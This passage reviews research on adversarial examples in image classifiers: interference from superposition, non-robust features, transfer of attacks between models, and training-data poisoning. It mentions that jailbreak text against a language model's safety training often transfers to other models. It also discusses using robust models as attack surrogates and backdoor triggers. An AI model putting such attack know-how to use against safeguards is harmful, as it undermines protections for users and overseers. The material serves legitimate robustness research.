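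To read feature j, the next layer takes the dot product of h with vⱼ. If every direction has a length of 1, the result is:

vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over every other feature i

The first term is the feature itself. The sum is interference, which depends on how strongly the other features are present and how much their directions overlap with vⱼ.

Suppose a classifier stores evidence for three classes in two numbers, using the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It reads the evidence for each class along that class's direction and picks the class with the highest reading. An input with evidence (1, 0.2, 0) belongs to class 1 and produces readings of 1, 0.2 and 0.76, so the classifier is right. Class 3 has no evidence, and its reading of 0.76 comes entirely from interference by the other two classes. If an attacker raises the evidence for class 2 from 0.2 to 0.6, class 1 still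 has the most evidence, but the readings become 1, 0.6 and 1.08, and the classifier picks class 3.

Interference can also add up over many features, just as small pixel changes do in the linear explanation. If a feature's direction overlaps by 0.1 with each of 50 others, raising all 50 by 0.1 adds 0.5 to the first feature's reading. A network can learn to suppress low readings, which is enough for ordinary images because few of the 50 features appear together in them, but an attacker can choose a combination that ordinary images never contain.

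### Gorton and Lewis's experiments

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea on small models that compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then try to reconstruct them. With W for the matrix of feature directions and b for an adjustable offset:

h = Wx, x′ = max(0, Wᵀh + b)

The researchers controlled superposition by changing how often each feature was present. When features are rare, they seldom interfere, and training packs more of them into the 20 numbers. The researchers trained 30 models, from one in which every feature was always present to one in which each was present 10% of the time. They then attacked the models with changes of up to 10% of the average input's length. Models with more superposition were more vulnerable, except that vulnerability dipped where the models stored features in pairs pointing in opposite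 directions.

Adversarial training also reduced superposition. In one pair of models, the average overlap between features was twice as high in the ordinary model as in the robust one. Some robust models resisted attacks better than expected from their amount of superposition, so the arrangement of the feature directions seems to matter as well as their number.

Nobody can directly count the features in a real network, so for ResNet18 Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to rebuild a layer's values from a few entries in a long learned list of features. With the same number of entries, the autoencoders rebuilt the layers of robust networks more accurately than those of ordinary ones. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and say they know of no other explanation. But a representation that encodes less about the image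 might also be easier to rebuild.

The autoencoders also showed that PGD activates many extra features. In the network's last stage, clean images activated an average of 126 features, images altered by the one-step sign method activated 128, and PGD examples activated 351. The increase under PGD is consistent with an attack that exploits interference, but it could also be a side effect of pushing the network into unfamiliar states. Gorton and Lewis could not change superposition in ResNet18 and measure the effect on robustness, so their evidence that superposition causes vulnerability comes only from the small models.

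### Predicting an attack from the geometry

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, asked whether the arrangement of directions predicts the attack itself. They trained linear networks on a synthetic task like the three-class example: each input contains evidence for several classes, and the right answer is the class with the most. A narrow layer in the middle forces the classes to share directions. With W for the matrix that compresses the input and w₁, w₂ and so on for the directions the network uses to read each class, the best way to turn class j into class k is:

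δ ∝ Wᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ)

In the three-class example, the best change for turning class 1 into class 3 is proportional to (−0.4, 0.8, 0.4). It raises the evidence for class 2 twice as much as the evidence for class 3. If all three directions were at right angles, the best change would be (−1, 0, 1), which would not affect the evidence for class 2.

The changes PGD found closely matched the formula's prediction, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random directions had a similarity of about zero. The match is partly expected, because in a linear network the formula is exactly the input gradient of the difference between two class scores, and PGD follows a closely related gradient.

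The control experiments are stronger evidence. When the middle layer had one dimension for each class, the network stored the classes at right angles, and 1,000 attempts at each budget produced no successful attack. Any change large enough to alter the network's answer also altered the true class. When the researchers kept one class at right angles to the rest, attacks between the other classes left that class's inputs unchanged. Adding classes while keeping the layer's width fixed steadily lowered robust accuracy.

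The researchers then put a narrow layer just before the final step of vision transformers, which are networks that process an image as a sequence of patches. In one case, an attack that turned a truck into a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as the overlaps between the class directions predicted. To measure this over many attacks, they compared the predicted and actual effects on every class except the original and the target:

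| Width of the layer ÷ number of classes | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: correlation between prediction and attack | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| CIFAR-10: clean accuracy | 58.7% | 79.0% | 87.4% | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-100: correlation between prediction and attack | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.34 |

The correlation falls as the layer widens and interference decreases, as the theory predicts. Part of the 0.89 correlation may come from the layer having only two dimensions, which leaves an attack few directions to move in. With ten dimensions for ten classes, the correlation was 0.16, but the image classifiers could still be fooled, unlike the networks in the synthetic task. Interference between the class directions therefore can't account for most of those attacks. Interference in earlier layers might, but the main experiments didn't measure it.

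The effect can also appear in networks without a deliberately narrow layer. When Stevinson and colleagues increased weight decay, a standard technique that keeps weights small during training, the representation used fewer of its 384 dimensions. The number needed to capture 95% of the variation fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

They conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. Simpler models confirm that it isn't necessary. A logistic regression that separates 3s from 7s has to store only one direction in 784 inputs, so nothing has to overlap, yet the sign method fooled it almost every time.

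### Whether non-robust features and superposition fit together

Both explanations could be right, because non-robust features are patterns in the data and superposition is a way of storing patterns. Adversarial training might discard the non-robust features, leaving fewer features to store and therefore less interference.

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) tested this sequence with the same kind of model that Gorton and Lewis used. He divided the 100 features into 30 robust ones, whose values he multiplied by 6.0, and 70 non-robust ones, whose values he multiplied by 0.2. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features at all four sparsity levels he tried. Ordinary training kept all 100 features at two of those levels.

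The result is exact partly because of how Elimadi defined the two groups. His non-robust features were just weak ones, with one-thirtieth the strength of the others. The model's loss is the squared error of its reconstruction, so ignoring a weak feature adds at most 0.04 to the loss, compared with 36 for a strong one. The attack could also change an input by several times a weak feature's largest possible value. Keeping the weak features therefore does little to reduce the loss of a model trained on attacked inputs. The experiment shows that the two explanations can work together, but real non-robust features also predict labels well, and this reconstruction task had no labels.

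Researchers still disagree about what makes a feature fragile. Ilyas's group argues that a feature is fragile because a small change to the image can reverse its relationship with the label. Stevinson's group argues that the same feature could be robust if a network stored it at right angles to the directions that matter for the network's decision, and fragile if it overlapped with them. A researcher could test this by training networks on the same images, changing only how they store a known feature, and measuring how easily an attacker can exploit it.

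### Why attacks transfer between models

Each explanation also includes a reason why an attack crafted on one model works on another. According to the linear explanation, models trained on the same task learn similar weights, so an input change that fools one usually fools the others. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* tested this by crafting attacks on a deep digit-recognition network and running them on two simpler models, a linear classifier and an RBF network. When the deep network and the linear classifier were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. For the deep network and the RBF network, the figure was 54.3%.

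Ilyas's group argued that models share non-robust features. When they trained five network designs on their relabelled images, the designs that learned most were also fooled most often by attacks from the original network. Nakkiran's results fit this pattern, since new networks learned almost nothing from the perturbations that didn't transfer.

Stevinson and colleagues could control how often attacks transferred between networks by changing which features appeared together in their synthetic data. When features appeared independently, each network arranged its directions differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When features appeared in pairs, 33% did. When the data linked all the classes in a ring, so that neighbouring classes tended to appear together, the networks learned nearly identical arrangements and 98% of attacks transferred. Attacks can transfer even when the networks'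 internal numbers differ, because rotating every direction in a representation by the same amount leaves the overlaps between directions unchanged, so the best attack on the input stays the same.

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) explains why an attack made directly on one network's representation may not work on another's. Suppose two networks give the same output for every input, but the second's representation is a rotated copy of the first's. An input that fools the first will always fool the second. But if the attacker adds the same fixed vector to both representations, the effect on the second network is the effect on the first multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the directions from which they read their outputs. In a large representation, a random rotation usually makes that angle close to 90 degrees, so the attack has almost no effect on the second network. The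 paper uses the same reasoning to explain why text that gets past a language model's safety training often works on other models that accept images, while images crafted for the same purpose usually don't.

Adversarial training can make attacks transfer more easily between models. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, pairs of ordinary classifiers were sensitive to different parts of an image, and attacks rarely transferred between them. Robust classifiers were sensitive to similar parts, even when their designs differed, and plain PGD transferred between them about as well as a method built for transfer. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) likewise found that attacks made on robust models work better on other models, and attributes this to robust models' reliance on whole objects rather than local textures. An attacker can therefore use a published robust model as a surrogate.

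### Gradients that people can recognise

An ordinary network's input gradient usually looks like noise, while a robust network's often follows the outlines of the object. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* reported in 2014 that adversarial training made a digit network's weights more localised and easier to interpret. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) compared two classifiers of organ scans and found the robust one's gradient more anatomically meaningful. These findings rest mostly on researchers judging the gradients and weights by eye.

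Ilyas's group gave a mathematical reason, which the cat-and-dog example illustrates. The best linear classifier divides each input's average by its variance, so its weights are 1/1 = 1 and 0.1/0.0025 = 40. The gradient points almost entirely along the second input, although cats and dogs differ mainly in the first, and it is 83 degrees away from the line from the average dog to the average cat. Adversarial training acts roughly as if every input had extra noise. For example, adding 0.5 to both variances gives weights of 0.67 and 0.20 and shrinks the angle to 11 degrees, so following the gradient now makes a dog look more like a typical cat.

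By the same reasoning, if an ordinary network relies on features that people don't see, an explanation of its decision can't be both accurate and easy for people to understand. A robust network may have clear gradients and still ignore differences that are obvious to a person. *Malevolent Machine Learning*, in Communications of the ACM, describes work by Jacobsen and colleagues in which completely different images led to the same prediction, and adversarially trained networks seemed more prone to this problem.

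Perturbations made to fool ordinary networks seem to affect people much less than the networks. In the attack on the classifier of 3s and 7s, the researchers could see no connection between the perturbation and either digit. HotFlip's character changes fooled a news classifier but barely affected human readers. Ilyas and colleagues inferred from the small size of their perturbations that people would still recognise the original class. But asking people to name what they see is a coarse test, because a perturbation could bias them slightly without changing their answer. Researchers could run a more sensitive test by showing people two altered versions of the same image and asking which looks more like a cat.

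### What contamination adds

A deception attack exploits features that a network has already learned, whereas a contamination attack can change which features it learns. Nakkiran pointed out that the relabelling experiment implies a contamination attack. If the attacker alters the images but keeps their correct labels, the new network learns the same faint features but associates them with different labels. Training on such images, each altered by a length of no more than 0.5, should therefore make the network give the attacker's shifted label to 43.7% of clean images. Fowl and colleagues later confirmed, using larger changes, that deception attacks make strong poisons.

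These experiments also show which features a network learns to rely on when the visible contents and the faint features point to different labels. In Nakkiran's repeat with ordinary PGD, the network followed the visible contents on 40.4% of clean images and the faint features on 23.7% when the attack limited the change per pixel. When the attack limited the overall length of the change to 2.5, the order reversed, with 27.3% for visible contents and 33.2% for faint features. Networks therefore don't always rely more on faint features, and an attacker can influence the balance by choosing the kind of change to make.

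A poison can use features that don't occur in the original data. A backdoor trigger predicts nothing in clean images, but it predicts a label once the attacker adds it to enough training examples with that label. By contrast, the altered frog that had the same representation as an airplane failed as a poison when training updated every layer, because the network learned features that separated the two.

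Poisoning might also work through superposition. In a synthetic task by Stevinson and colleagues, the features that appeared together determined how the network arranged its directions, and that arrangement determined which attacks succeeded. An attacker who changed which features appear together in the training data might therefore create an overlap to exploit later, without planting a trigger. The researchers varied these combinations to study transfer, not to poison a model, so it is unknown whether a small number of poisons could have this effect.
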